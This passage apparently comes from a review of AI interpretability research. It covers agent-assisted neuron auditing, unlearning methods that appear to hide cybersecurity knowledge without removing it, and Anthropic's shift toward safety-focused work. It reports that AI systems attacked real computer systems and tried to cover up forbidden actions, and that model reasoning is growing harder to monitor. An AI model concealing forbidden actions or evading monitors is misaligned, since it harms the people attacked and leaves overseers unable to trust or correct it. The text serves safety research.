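Using an agent can also remove some of the preparation. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose relevant neurons, so they needed no dictionary. They also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden.

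In the same project, they studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer about to publish a model's weights because it had "unlearned" such knowledge would have good reason to wait.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

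One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to these actions, and often can't tell from the output alone.

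The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while continuing some basic research. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on such tools, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
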